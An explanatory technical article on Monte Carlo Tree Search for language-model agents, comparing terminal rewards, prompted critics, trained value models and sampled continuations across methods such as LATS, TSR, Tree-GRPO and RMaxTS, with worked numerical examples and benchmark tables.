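# Dense and Sparse Rewards in Monte Carlo Tree Search for Language-Model Agents: What Learned Critics Add and What They Cost

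## How tree search over text actions works and where its rewards come from

Monte Carlo Tree Search (MCTS) is a planning method that grows a tree of possible action sequences and spends more effort on the branches that have produced better results. Rémi Coulom introduced it in 2006 for computer Go, according to *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang et al., 2026), a survey of search methods for large language models. More recently, researchers have applied it to language-model agents. Such an agent reads a task, writes a command as text (a search query, a click on a web page, or a call to a software tool), reads the result, and continues until it ends the task. Without search, it follows a single sequence of actions, and an early mistake tends to spoil everything after it. Tree search lets the agent try several sequences and compare them before committing to one.

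The search needs scores to compare unfinished attempts, but most agent tasks give only one score, at the end, for whether the agent succeeded. Designers therefore add intermediate scores. They may prompt a language model to grade the attempt so far, train a model to grade it, or use a measurement such as the share of software tests that a program passes. These scores can save a lot of undirected trial and error. They can also be wrong, take a lot of computation, or measure something slightly different from success at the task, and the search still uses them to decide where to look next.

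### The agent as a decision process

Tree search needs states, actions and rewards, so the first job is to describe the agent in those terms. In *SPIRAL* (2025), Zhang, Ganapavarapu and colleagues do this for an agent that plans with software tools. The state after $t$ steps is the history so far,

$$s_t = (a_0, o_1, a_1, o_2, \ldots, a_{t-1}, o_t),$$

where each $a$ is an action and each $o$ is the observation that came back. The possible actions are the available tool calls plus a special one, "finish". The reward is zero at every step until the agent finishes, and only then does a check of the whole plan produce a number. Formally the agent tries to maximise the expected sum of its rewards, but with zeros everywhere except at the end, that sum is just the final reward.

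Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2024) use nearly the same description in *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models* (LATS). They also include the task text in the state and count "thoughts" as actions. Thoughts are passages of reasoning that the model writes for its own later use and that change nothing outside the model. A step in the tree can therefore be a paragraph of reasoning as well as an external action such as a click.

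The history is only a stand-in for the environment's full state, part of which the agent never sees. A web shop, for example, has hidden stock levels and session data. *TSR* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats agent tasks as partially observable, with the agent choosing actions based on its observations. The paper's shopping example also shows that a terminal reward reveals little about the agent's progress. The agent has to search for an item, open its page, pick the right colour and click "buy". If it completes the first three steps but misses the last click, its reward is zero, the same as if it had done nothing.

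### One iteration of the search

Each node of the tree is a state, and each edge is an action. A node $s$ stores the number of visits $N(s)$ and the average return $V(s)$ of those visits. Each iteration of the search has four phases.

Selection starts at the root and walks down the tree, at each level taking the child with the highest UCT score (the letters stand for "upper confidence bounds applied to trees", a rule that Kocsis and Szepesvári published in 2006):

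$$\mathrm{UCT}(s) = V(s) + w\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(p)}{N(s)}}$$

Here $p$ is the parent of $s$, and $w$ is a constant that the designer sets. The first term favours branches that have done well. The square root adds a bonus for rarely visited nodes, which shrinks each time the search visits $s$ and grows slowly when the search visits its siblings instead. The walk stops at a leaf, a node without children.

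Expansion then adds one or more children to the leaf. In a language-model agent, the program generates these children by giving the model the history and sampling one or more next actions from it.

Evaluation assigns a number $r$ to the new node. In textbook MCTS, $r$ comes from a rollout, in which the program continues from that node, often with random actions, until the task ends. Much of the work on language-model agents is about finding a replacement for the rollout.

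Backpropagation carries $r$ back up the path to the root. Every node on the path counts one more visit and folds the new number into its average:

$$V_{\text{new}}(s) = \frac{V_{\text{old}}(s)\,(N(s)-1) + r}{N(s)},$$

with $N(s)$ already including the new visit. Zhang and colleagues store the running total instead and divide by the visit count when they need the average, which comes to the same thing. Not everybody averages. Wei and colleagues recommend passing up the best result for tasks with a reliable yes-or-no check, such as code with tests, and averaging where single results are noisy.

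PUCT, a widely used variant of the selection rule, multiplies the bonus by the probability that the model assigned to the action, so the search takes longer to visit unlikely actions.

When the budget runs out, the program has to pick a plan from the tree, and the formulas above don't specify how. *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (Hao, Gu and colleagues, 2023), which presents the method RAP ("reasoning via planning"), lists three options: follow the highest-valued action at each step from the root down, take the single path that earned the most reward in any iteration, or take the path to the most visited leaf. Hao, Gu and colleagues found that the second option often worked best. It depends heavily on accurate scores, because one inflated score can cause the program to pick a worse path.

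### Two iterations with numbers

Suppose the task is to buy a blue kettle, and the agent has just seen a page of search results. The model proposes opening the first result (action A) or narrowing the search to blue kettles (action B). A critic, a model that scores unfinished attempts, gives A 0.60 and B 0.50. The nodes for A and B now have one visit each, the root has two, and $w$ is 1.

In the first iteration, both nodes have one visit and therefore equal bonuses, so the search selects A for its higher average. To expand A, the model proposes choosing a colour, but the page offers the kettle only in red. The critic scores the new node 0.10, and backpropagation lowers A's average to (0.60 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.35.

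In the second iteration, B has the higher average and fewer visits, so the search expands it. A suitable kettle appears, and the critic scores the new node 0.90. The average of B rises to 0.70 and that of the root to 0.525.

| | A: visits, average | B: visits, average | UCT of A | UCT of B | Chosen | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iteration 1 | 1, 0.60 | 1, 0.50 | 1.43 | 1.33 | A | 0.10 |
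| Iteration 2 | 2, 0.35 | 1, 0.50 | 1.09 | 1.55 | B | 0.90 |
| Afterwards | 2, 0.35 | 2, 0.70 | 1.18 | 1.53 | B next | |

The constant $w$ can change which branch the search picks. If the node under A had scored 0.50 instead of 0.10, A's average would be 0.55, still above B's. With $w = 1$, the search would go to B (1.55 against 1.29 for A), because B has been visited less. With $w = 0.1$, it would stay with A (0.62 against 0.60 for B). Zhang and colleagues set $w$ to 1.5, which leads to a good deal of exploration when scores lie between 0 and 1.

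All the information in this example came from the critic. If the search had waited for a completed purchase, every score so far would have been zero, and the formula would have depended only on visit counts.

### What changes when the moves are text

Board games gave MCTS its reputation, and three of their conveniences disappear here. (One complication disappears too: an agent has no opponent, so the search only has to find a good sequence of its own actions.)

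A Go player chooses among at most 361 points, but an agent that writes free text has no such list, so the program can only sample a few actions from the model and treat those as the options. Zhou and colleagues sample five at a time in most of their experiments; Zhang and colleagues generate one per expansion. How open the choice is depends on the task. In Blocksworld, a puzzle about stacking blocks, Hao and colleagues could generate every legal move. Where sampling is necessary, repeated samples from one model tend to resemble each other. *SYMPHONY* (Zhu, Tang and Yue, 2026) is designed around this problem and mixes several different models to get more varied branches. The UCT bonus can't solve it, because it only directs the search to neglected children already in the tree, not to actions the model never proposed.

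Each search step also takes much longer in a language-model agent than in a game program. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), the game program AlphaZero evaluated about 80,000 positions a second in chess, 40,000 in shogi and 16,000 in Go. In a language-model agent, every new node takes at least one call to a large model, and usually more. Zhang and colleagues allow 50 iterations per task, and Wei and colleagues give 20 to 50 rollouts as typical for agents. When Zhou and colleagues ran LATS with GPT-3.5 on HotPotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia article, a successful search took about 67 nodes on average. Averaging over thousands of visits can smooth out an evaluator's errors, but in a tree of 67 nodes most branches get a handful of visits, often just one, so a single bad score can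 make the search neglect a good branch from then on.

Tree search needs to return to earlier states, which is easy for a chess program. Zhou and colleagues argue that it is just as easy in many language tasks, because one can paste the earlier text back into the model. This restores the model's context, but the environment must also be in its earlier state. That holds when actions only look things up, as with the Wikipedia searches in HotPotQA, but not when an agent has sent an e-mail or paid for a kettle. Zhou and colleagues name the assumption that states can be restored as one of the method's two main limitations, along with the computation it requires. A program can get around this limitation by resetting a test copy of the environment or by searching inside a simulation, though a plan found in a simulation is only as good as the simulation.

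### Where an evaluation can come from

A reward is sparse if it is zero at almost every step, usually because only the end of the task produces one. It is dense if there is a number at every step, or at most of them. Designers have used seven sources for the number that goes into backpropagation:

- A terminal check marks the finished attempt, as in the HotPotQA experiments of Zhou and colleagues, where the environment tells the agent whether its answer is correct.
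- A rollout plays on from the node to the end, or to a fixed depth, and uses what it finds there; Hao and colleagues run theirs inside a language model that predicts each next state.
- A prompted critic is a language model with instructions to read the attempt so far and finish with a score.
- A trained critic is a model that someone has fitted to data for this purpose, for example a process reward model (PRM), which scores single steps of a solution.
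- A simulator plus a critic lets one model predict what an action would bring about while another judges the action, so that nothing has to happen in the real environment.
- Hand-written milestones give credit for checkable progress, such as the Blocksworld reward of Hao and colleagues, which grows with the number of goal conditions that the blocks already meet.
- A measured score comes from running the unfinished work, as when Zhou and colleagues back up the share of tests that a candidate program passes.

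These categories overlap. In the last case, a language model wrote the tests, four per problem, and the real test suite ran only after the search had ended. The "measured" score was therefore agreement with a model's prediction of what the program should do. Mixtures are also common. AlphaLLM, one system in the survey by Wei and colleagues, uses a weighted sum of a value estimate, a step score and an outcome score.

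*GLIDE* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls the evaluation of intermediate steps a central bottleneck and describes the choice between trained and prompted critics as a dilemma. Trained critics need data from the task, a training run and extra computation at every node. Prompted critics need no training, but they may give high scores to fluent steps that are wrong, and different models score on different scales. *GLIDE* instead computes a score from the internal activations of the model that produced the step, without using a judge.

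Attempts to correct a prompted score can introduce oddities of their own. In *SYMPHONY* the evaluating model returns a value $Z$ and a confidence $C$, both between 0 and 1, and the search uses

$$R = Z\,(1 - E), \qquad E = -C\ln C - (1-C)\ln(1-C).$$

The quantity $E$ is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability $C$. It is largest at $C = 0.5$, where it reduces a value of 0.80 to about 0.25. At $C = 0.9$, the same value is reduced only to about 0.54. The formula is symmetric around $C = 0.5$, so a reported confidence of 0.1 also gives about 0.54. If $C$ means confidence in the score, a score with 10% confidence therefore gets the same weight as one with 90% confidence.

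### Value estimates and step rewards

Papers use "dense reward" for two quantities that behave quite differently in a search. A value estimate predicts the return from a state onward. The search backs up this prediction as if it were the result of a rollout, instead of playing to the end. A step reward is credit for one action and doesn't predict later returns, so the search has to add it to the rewards of the other steps on the path.

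Tree search with learned value estimates has a precedent in Go. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) presented AlphaGo, which used a policy network to select moves and evaluated positions by combining a value network's forecast with the results of fast rollouts. AlphaGo Zero dropped the rollouts, which showed that a learned value can replace them altogether. AlphaZero extended that design to chess and shogi, and *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, credits it as the first program to be both general and strong. However, the value network learned from the winners of finished games with exact rules, whereas a prompted critic has usually had no training on the outcomes of the task it judges. The Go results are therefore better evidence for trained critics than for prompted ones.

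Hao and colleagues use step rewards. Their $r(s,a)$ rates a single action, for instance by the probability the model gave it or by the model's answer when asked whether the step is correct. The estimate for an action combines the rewards of the steps that follow.

Confusing value estimates with step rewards can reverse a decision. Suppose a critic scores how promising each state is, giving 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 along a short path to the goal and 0.5 at each step of a wandering five-step path. If the scores are value estimates, only the latest one on each path matters, and the short path wins by 0.9 to 0.5. If the program adds them up as step rewards, the wandering path wins by 2.5 to 2.1 because it is longer. There are known conditions under which added rewards leave the best plan unchanged, and a plain sum of these scores does not meet them. The beam search of Djuhera and colleagues, which keeps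 only the few best partial attempts at each turn, also ranks by accumulated scores. The risk is smaller there because it compares attempts of the same length, which MCTS does not guarantee.

Some designs fall between step rewards and rollout results. Zhang and colleagues describe their critic as a source of dense rewards, and it judges the merit of one proposed action, as a step reward would. But the search blends that score half and half with a check that the action is valid, then averages the result into every node above it, as it would the result of a rollout. A node's value is therefore the average merit of the steps tried at and below it, so a branch full of sensible steps can have a high average without ever reaching the goal.

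## Searching with the terminal reward alone

A terminal reward doesn't have this weakness, because a branch earns it only by reaching the goal. But most attempts at a hard task fail, and until one succeeds, every reward is zero and there is no basis in the rewards for choosing one branch over another.

### Why zeros stall the search

When every return is zero, the UCT score consists only of the exploration bonus, which is highest for the sibling with the fewest visits. The search therefore visits siblings in turn for any positive exploration weight $w$. With three children per node and one new node per iteration, 50 iterations fill the first three levels of the tree (3 + 9 + 27 = 39 nodes) and place the other 11 nodes on the fourth. If the task takes ten steps, the search reaches steps five to ten only through rollouts.

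Rollouts rarely succeed in long tasks. Suppose the agent picks a good action with 70% probability at each step, and one bad action ruins the attempt. A ten-step rollout then succeeds with probability $0.7^{10}$, or 2.8%.

| Steps in the task | One rollout succeeds | 30 rollouts all fail | Rollouts needed for an even chance of one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16.8% | 0.4% | 4 |
| 10 | 2.8% | 42% | 25 |
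| 20 | 0.08% | 98% | 869 |

These assumptions are rough. Agents can often recover from a mistake, for instance by going back from the wrong web page, which makes success likelier than in the table. But mistakes tend to repeat. A model that misreads the task once will probably misread it in most of the 30 rollouts, so extra rollouts help less than the table implies.

Even when some rollouts succeed, early steps are hard to judge. In the ten-step task, a node reached by four good actions leads to success in 11.8% of its continuations ($0.7^6$). Five continuations from it all fail 53% of the time, so more often than not the search can't tell it from a dead end. After eight good actions the success rate is 49%, and five continuations all fail only 3% of the time. The terminal reward therefore separates good branches from bad ones late in the task, when few decisions remain. Even a perfect checker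 can't rank two early branches whose continuations have all failed. This may be why Zhang and colleagues saw no improvement when they gave plain MCTS more iterations.

### Scoring a prefix by playing it to the end

One remedy is to spend more rollouts on each unfinished attempt. Djuhera and colleagues tested this in an appendix on "heuristic-free" search. Their method, trajectory-search rollouts (TSR), uses search only during training. It searches for good attempts at each practice task, then uses a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm to train the agent's model on the attempts it keeps.

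The experiments ran Qwen2.5-3B, a small open language model, on two tasks. In FrozenLake, the agent has five turns to cross a grid of ice without falling into a hole. A move goes in the intended direction one time in three and otherwise slips sideways. The only reward is 1 for reaching the goal. In WebShop, the agent has ten turns to find and buy a product that matches a description.

At each turn the program samples candidate actions, plays each one on to the end of the episode $C$ times, and averages the terminal rewards $R$:

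$$\hat{S}(\tau, a) = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C} R(\tau^{(c)})$$

Here $\tau$ is the attempt so far, $a$ is the candidate action and $\tau^{(c)}$ is one completed continuation. This applies the rollout evaluation of textbook MCTS to every candidate. Greedy search keeps only the best prefix at each turn, lookahead search examines a short continuation tree before choosing an action, and beam search keeps several prefixes. Best-of-N search samples 32 complete attempts and keeps the best 16, without evaluating prefixes. The baseline samples attempts without search and trains on the quarter of the tasks whose outcomes varied most.

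The table gives success rates on 256 held-out tasks, averaged over three training runs. "Budget" means the compute used to generate attempts, relative to the baseline.

| How the program chose training attempts | Score for unfinished attempts | Budget | FrozenLake | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | none | 1× | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| Baseline, more samples | none | 2× | 49.5% | 72.1% |
| Baseline, more samples | none | 4× | 49.8% | 72.8% |
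| Best-of-N | none | 2× | 51.0% | 73.3% |
| Beam | reward so far | 2× | 53.4% | 75.9% |
| Greedy | sampled continuations | no figure | 57.0% | 79.2% |
| Lookahead | sampled continuations | no figure | 58.0% | 80.0% |
| Beam | sampled continuations | no figure | 59.1% | 82.9% |
| Beam | hand-written progress score | 2× | 60.7% | 85.3% |

When beam search ranks prefixes by the reward earned so far, most of the rewards it compares are zero, and it beats the baseline by only 4.7 points on FrozenLake and 5.6 on WebShop. Sampling continuations raises the lead to 10.4 and 12.6 points. A hand-written score, which measures distance to the goal and penalises holes on FrozenLake and rewards milestones and matching keywords on WebShop, gives leads of 12.0 and 15.0 points. Sampling thus recovered about 85% of the gain from the hand-written score without anyone having to define a measure of progress.

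Sampled continuations also did slightly better than a trained critic. Djuhera and colleagues trained a value model on the baseline's attempts to predict eventual success from what the agent had observed. Beam search with this critic reached 57.6% and 81.4%. Both methods estimate the chance of success from the current point, but the critic predicts it from past attempts, so it doesn't need new continuations. Sampling's lead of 1.5 points is small when results vary by 1.0 to 1.3 points between runs.

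Those continuations add many environment steps. Djuhera and colleagues list them only as "additional MC compute", but the steps can be roughly counted. Their standard beam search tries four actions per turn and delivers two finished attempts. In a ten-turn task this takes 40 environment steps, against 20 for two attempts without search. Running one continuation to the end from each candidate action raises the total to as many as 220 steps, 11 times as many as plain sampling. Four continuations per action raise it to as many as 760 steps, or 38 times as many. The baseline never got more than four times its normal budget, so Djuhera and colleagues present this unequal comparison as a robustness analysis. Still, the baseline had almost stopped improving by then, so a larger budget would probably not have closed the gap.

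The gain is also an average over tasks. On the same FrozenLake tasks, the agent trained with beam search and continuations succeeded where the best-of-N agent failed in 23.2% of cases, and the reverse happened in 15.1%. On WebShop, the figures were 18.9% and 9.2%.

These results carry over only partly to an agent that searches while it acts. They support scoring prefixes by sampled continuations, but none of these strategies uses UCT, so the rest of MCTS remains untested. Training also makes the reward less sparse over time. Before training, the model succeeded on 3.0% of WebShop tasks, close to the 2.8% in the ten-step example above. Each training update starts from 256 attempts, of which about eight would succeed at that rate. The model learns from those, so later batches contain more successes. An agent that searches at test time with a fixed model does not improve in this way, and at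 a 3% success rate most of its continuations return zero.

Searching too widely during training can also hurt performance. When Djuhera and colleagues widened the beam to 30 prefixes, using the hand-written score, FrozenLake success fell to 45.1%, below the baseline. They suggest that the attempts the search kept were too unlike the model's usual behaviour for the training algorithm to learn much from them.

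### Comparing branches that share a beginning

In TSR, the program plays continuations to score a prefix. *Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ji, Ma and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the continuations as training examples. Its method, Tree-GRPO, builds on GRPO ("group relative policy optimization"), which samples several attempts at the same task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Ordinary GRPO gives every step of an attempt the same credit, so it reinforces even a bad search query if the attempt succeeds.

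Tree-GRPO can judge individual steps from final outcomes alone, without a critic. It starts with a few complete attempts, picks random points in them, and has the model continue from those points in new ways. Suppose the original attempt has three steps and fails, a branch from after step one succeeds, and a branch from after step two fails. The rewards are 0, 1 and 0, so subtracting their average gives the attempts scores of −1/3, +2/3 and −1/3. (The method also divides by the standard deviation, which changes only the scale.) Step one is in all three attempts, so its scores sum to zero. The original step two is in both failures and gets a total of −2/3, while the step that replaced it gets +2/3.

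Branches also take less compute than fresh attempts because they reuse the beginning of an earlier attempt. On average, a branch uses half the compute of a full attempt, so two full attempts with two branches each yield six attempts for about the compute of four.

Ji and colleagues trained agents to answer questions with a search engine. The table shows the share of answers that Qwen2.5-3B got exactly right, averaged over four sets of questions that each require several facts. The budget per question is measured in full attempts. Where they tried several tree shapes, the table gives the best result.

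| Budget | Independent attempts | Tree-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14.9% | 31.6% |
| 4 | 31.8% | 36.8% |
| 8 | 31.4% | 36.4% |
| 16 | 33.9% | 37.3% |

Tree-GRPO's gain over independent attempts is largest when the budget is small, and with a budget of 4 it beat independent attempts with a budget of 16. The gain did not rise or fall steadily with model size. At a budget of 4, it was 7.8 points for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, 1.4 points with 7 billion, and 3.5 points with 14 billion. On questions that need only one fact, the largest model gained 0.6 points. Such questions usually take one search and one answer, so a tree has few intermediate steps to compare.

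Some of the improvement comes from having more attempts. At a budget of 4, Ji and colleagues also ran a version that built the trees but compared each attempt only with the average of all attempts on the question. It scored 33.8%, two points above independent attempts. Adding the comparison within each tree contributed the other three points. With only three attempts per tree, training on that comparison alone collapsed, because a branch can succeed by luck and one lucky success greatly changes an average of three outcomes. With seven attempts per tree, training was stable and reached 34.6%.

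Tree-GRPO doesn't use UCT either. Ji and colleagues pick branching points at random because MCTS has to finish one rollout before it chooses the next, while language-model software runs fastest when it handles many requests at once.

### A bonus for reaching something new

An earlier approach, from theorem proving, kept UCT. Xin, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5*, searched for proofs in Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. A Lean proof is a series of commands called tactics, each of which changes the list of things still to prove. The reward is 1 for a complete proof and 0 otherwise, which they described as accurate but sparse. Because the search stops at the first complete proof, every return it backs up before then is zero, so the terminal reward never influences which branch it selects.

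Their search, RMaxTS, replaces that reward with a bonus for novelty. In each iteration, the model writes a whole proof from the selected node, Lean finds the first error, and the program discards everything from there on. The tactics before the error become new nodes, unless they lead to states already in the tree. The iteration earns 1 if it adds at least one new node and 0 otherwise. New nodes get harder to find as the tree grows, so old rewards make a branch look better than it is. RMaxTS therefore multiplies the weight of each past result by 0.99 at each further visit.

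Xin and colleagues compared versions of the search on miniF2F, a set of 244 test problems at the level of school competitions, with 102,400 generated proofs per problem:

| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Independent proofs, no search | 60.2% |
| UCT with all returns at zero | 61.1% |
| Novelty bonus with the ordinary UCT average | 60.7% |
| RMaxTS (novelty bonus with discounting) | 62.7% |

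UCT with zero returns did about as well as no search, as the formula predicts. RMaxTS solved about six more problems than independent sampling and four more than UCT with zero returns. Xin and colleagues give no error range at this budget, but at a quarter of that budget RMaxTS was again ahead by 1.2 and 1.4 points, with a standard deviation of about half a point. So the bonus probably helped modestly, and only together with the discounting.

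Adding a true but useless fact to the list of known facts creates a new state without bringing the search closer to a proof. A web agent could likewise keep earning a bonus for new states by opening irrelevant pages. The damage is limited because the bonus only directs the search, and Lean still checks whether a proof is valid. Xin and colleagues regarded a critic for incomplete proofs as the natural next step and left it to future work.

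Since then, the strongest published results have mostly come from methods without a search tree. One tree-search prover reached a silver medal at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad and 56% on PutnamBench, a set of 672 university competition problems, according to *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026). By the time of that paper, though, methods that write whole proofs dominated the PutnamBench leaderboard. In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) put a general-purpose model, GPT-5.5, in a simple loop. The model edits a proof, Lean returns the errors and remaining goals after each edit, and the model continues until a final check accepts the proof or the money runs out. This loop solved 670 of the 672 problems with one run per problem. *Numina Fuse* (2026) lists five systems that report solving all 672 as of 30 September 2026, although Moalla and colleagues consider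 the two problems they didn't solve unsolvable. Moalla and colleagues left out miniF2F because modern models have essentially saturated it.

The loop has dense feedback, in a sense, because Lean responds to every edit. The model reads each response as text, so it doesn't have to be reduced to a score. Moalla and colleagues didn't run MCTS with the same models, so their results don't rule out a benefit from tree search. They did compare the loop with Goedel-Architect, which splits a proof into lemmas and assigns them to separate agents. With the same model, one run of the loop solved 598 problems at an estimated $1.08 each, and the best of four runs of Goedel-Architect solved 597 at $1.47.

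### The check and its price

A search that uses only the terminal reward never counts a plausible but unfinished branch as a success, provided the check tests the right thing. Lean is about as reliable as a check can be, but it only establishes that a proof matches the formal statement as written. When Moalla and colleagues ran their system on a collection of formalised research conjectures, it found several statements that didn't express the intended conjecture. The formal version of the Poincaré conjecture lacked a hypothesis, and the system produced a short, valid disproof of that version. Checks for everyday tasks are looser. For their hardest web questions, Ji and colleagues used the word overlap between the agent's answer and a reference answer as the reward, so a wrong answer can earn partial credit if it shares enough words with the right one.

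Searching with the terminal reward alone also requires a lot of computation and an environment that the program can rewind. For AppWorld, a set of simulated phone and web applications, Djuhera and colleagues saved the complete state at every branching point, including the applications' databases. The number of attempts needed grows quickly with the length of the task. At the 70% success rate per step assumed earlier, a 20-step task takes about 1,250 rollouts for each success. If every rollout runs its full length, each non-zero return takes about 25,000 model calls.

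## LATS: a prompted critic that sees real observations

A language model can grade an unfinished attempt with one more model call, which takes far less computation than playing hundreds of rollouts. LATS, which Zhou and colleagues released in 2023 and published in 2024, established this approach. It ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which newer models have long since overtaken, so its scores are out of date. Its design is still in use, and later papers rerun it as a baseline. Its experiments also remain useful for working out how much a prompted critic contributes.

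### The six operations

LATS repeats six operations until the agent succeeds or has used up its attempts (50 per question on HotPotQA):

1. Selection walks down the tree by UCT.
2. Expansion samples five actions and executes each of them in the environment, which returns five observations.
3. Evaluation gives each of the five new nodes a score.
4. Simulation continues to the end of the task. At every level it samples and scores new children and follows the one with the highest value.
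5. Backpropagation averages the final reward into every node on the path.
6. Reflection follows a failed attempt. The model writes a short account of what went wrong and what to try instead, and LATS adds this text to the later prompts of both the agent and the critic.

A node's value is the average of the critic's score and the terminal rewards from attempts through that node. A new node starts with the critic's score and a visit count of one, as if the score were the result of a first visit, so the score carries less weight as real outcomes accumulate. If the critic gives a node 0.70 and the first attempt through it fails, its value drops to (0.70 + 0) / 2 = 0.35, and after another failure to 0.23.

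On HotPotQA, as in the Lean proof searches, every reward before the first success is zero. These zeros lower the value of branches the agent has already tried, so any positive reason to prefer a branch must come from the critic.

### The value formula

LATS scores a node with a weighted average of two numbers:

$$V(s) = \lambda\,\mathrm{LM}(s) + (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{SC}(s)$$

$\mathrm{LM}(s)$ is a "correctness score" from 1 to 10 that the model is prompted to give after analysing the attempt so far. $\mathrm{SC}(s)$ is a self-consistency score, based on the idea that an action is more likely to be right if the model proposes it repeatedly from the same state. Zhou and colleagues give no formula for it, but the simplest reading is the share of samples that agree. Suppose three of five samples propose the same search query and the critic gives the result 8 out of 10. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the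 setting for HotPotQA, the node's value is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.70. With $\lambda = 0.8$, the setting for WebShop, it is 0.76.

Self-consistency needs no extra model calls, since the samples already exist. But it measures how often the model proposes an action, so a mistake that the model keeps repeating scores well. There is little direct evidence that self-consistency helps. On Game of 24, a puzzle about combining four numbers to make 24, LATS solved 22 of 50 games (44%) with it and 20 (40%) without it.

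Zhou and colleagues describe the model's grade as an estimate of future reward, but under the HotPotQA prompt, an unfinished attempt counts as correct if its steps so far are correct. A worked example in the prompt gives 10 out of 10 to an attempt consisting of a single sensible Wikipedia search. A critic that follows this example will give the same 10 to an attempt one step from the answer. The grade is therefore closer to a score for past steps than to a forecast, although the search uses it as a forecast.

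### Why the critic scores after the observation

Tree of Thoughts (ToT), an earlier method that searches over passages of reasoning, also uses a prompted critic, but its critic scores those passages without any response from an environment. LATS executes each action first and then scores the result.

Seeing real observations makes the critic's evaluation easier. Suppose the agent searches Wikipedia for a person. Before the search, the critic can only judge whether the query seems sensible. Afterwards, it can use the result to judge whether the search found the right article, an article about a namesake, or a list of similar titles because no such page exists. It no longer has to predict the immediate effect of the action, though it still has to predict whether the branch will lead to the goal.

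The argument is plausible, but none of the ablations (experiments that remove one component at a time) tests scoring before the observation. The method also has to carry out all five candidate actions, including the four it may never follow up.

### How much of the HotPotQA gain belongs to the critic

Zhou and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on 100 HotPotQA questions. ReAct, the plain agent, alternates between reasoning and acting. Reflexion repeats whole attempts without tree search and writes reflections between them.

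| Method | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| ReAct, one attempt | 32% |
| ReAct, best of 50 attempts | 38% |
| ReAct, best of 250 attempts | 42% |
| Reflexion | 51% |
| LATS without the critic's score | 37% |
| LATS, one new action per expansion | 48% |
| LATS without reflection | 58% |
| LATS | 63% |
| LATS, reasoning only, no Wikipedia | 62% |
| LATS, reasoning first, then Wikipedia if that fails | 71% |

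Removing the critic's score costs 26 points and leaves LATS level with repeated ReAct attempts, as one would expect when the search has only zeros to go on. (Zhou and colleagues describe this ablation in one place as removing the model's score and in another as removing the whole evaluation step, so it's unclear whether self-consistency remained.)

But 26 points probably overstates what the critic adds. The version without a critic presumably still wrote reflections, yet it scored 14 points lower than Reflexion, which has reflections and no tree. An unguided tree seems to have been worse than no tree, and part of the critic's contribution was to make up for that loss. The critic and the tree together add 12 points over Reflexion.

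Varying the number of actions sampled per expansion gives a similar estimate. With one action, the critic has little to compare, and LATS reaches 48% accuracy. Accuracy rises to 58% with three actions, 63% with five and 65% with ten. Sampling more actions also gives LATS more chances to find the answer by chance, but that doesn't explain much of the rise, since 250 independent ReAct attempts reached only 42%. A gain of 12 to 15 points from guided search is therefore a more reasonable estimate than 26.

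Reflection seems to matter less once the agent uses tree search. Removing it lowers the score by five points, which is about the standard error of each score with 100 questions. Scores also vary across the tables. LATS with the same settings is listed at both 63% and 61%, and the ToT baseline at both 39% and 49%.

Wikipedia observations alone added little on HotPotQA. LATS answered 62% of the questions without them and 63% with them. GPT-3.5 had already learned many of the facts in training, and using the search tool well is a separate task. Observations helped more when LATS turned to them after reasoning alone had failed, and this combined version reached 71%. HotPotQA is therefore weak evidence that the critic needs real observations.

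All of these search results also depend on access to the correct answer, which let the agent stop at a right answer and keep trying after a wrong one. The 63% is therefore the share of questions for which the search found the right answer within 50 attempts. In real use, the agent would have to choose which answer to submit, so this and every other absolute score would be lower. Access to the answer doesn't explain the lead over Reflexion, which had the same help. Reflection also depends on this access, because the agent reflects only after learning that it has failed.

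### WebShop and HumanEval

On WebShop, the average score measures how many of the requested attributes the purchased product has, and the success rate counts only purchases that meet every condition. With GPT-3.5 and 50 shopping tasks, the results were:

| Method | Average score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct, best of 30 attempts | 59.1 | 32.0% |
| Reflexion | 64.2 | 35.0% |
| LATS | 75.9 | 38.0% |
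| Fine-tuned language model | 67.5 | 45.0% |
| Human expert | 82.1 | 59.6% |

On WebShop, LATS beats Reflexion by almost 12 points on average score but by only three on success rate, which is one or two tasks out of 50. The fine-tuned model has a lower average score than LATS but a higher success rate. LATS apparently found many products that were nearly right. The reward encourages this because WebShop gives partial credit for such products and the search propagates that credit up the tree.

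Zhou and colleagues did not test LATS without its critic on WebShop. In the closest experiment, reported in *SYMPHONY*, Zhu and colleagues removed only the confidence weighting from their prompted critic. With three small open models, WebShop success fell from 56% to 49% and HotPotQA accuracy from 59% to 51%, so the weighting seems to help despite its odd symmetry. Their comparison with LATS is less reliable because they label the baseline as GPT-4 but use the figures that Zhou and colleagues reported for GPT-3.5. Some of *SYMPHONY*'s lead may therefore come from better models.

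The best-known LATS result is 92.7% with GPT-4 on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. This result has little to do with the prompted critic, because each action is a complete program, so LATS skips the simulation and uses the share of tests passed as the reward. The result shows that feedback from running code is valuable, but LATS's lead over Reflexion shrank with a stronger model, from 15.7 points with GPT-3.5 (83.8% against 68.1%) to 1.7 points, or about three problems, with GPT-4 (92.7% against 91.0%).

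A successful LATS search on HotPotQA used about 173,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) on average, and failed searches used more. Zhou and colleagues recommend LATS for difficult tasks, or when performance matters more than efficiency.

### Best-first search on copies of real websites

WebShop is a simplified shop with a handful of page types. *Tree Search for Language Model Agents* (Koh, McAleer and colleagues, 2024) applied a similar critic to more realistic sites. It used WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on copies of popular kinds of website, and VisualWebArena, which adds 910 tasks that require the agent to understand images. The sites run on the researchers' own machines, so the program can reset them.

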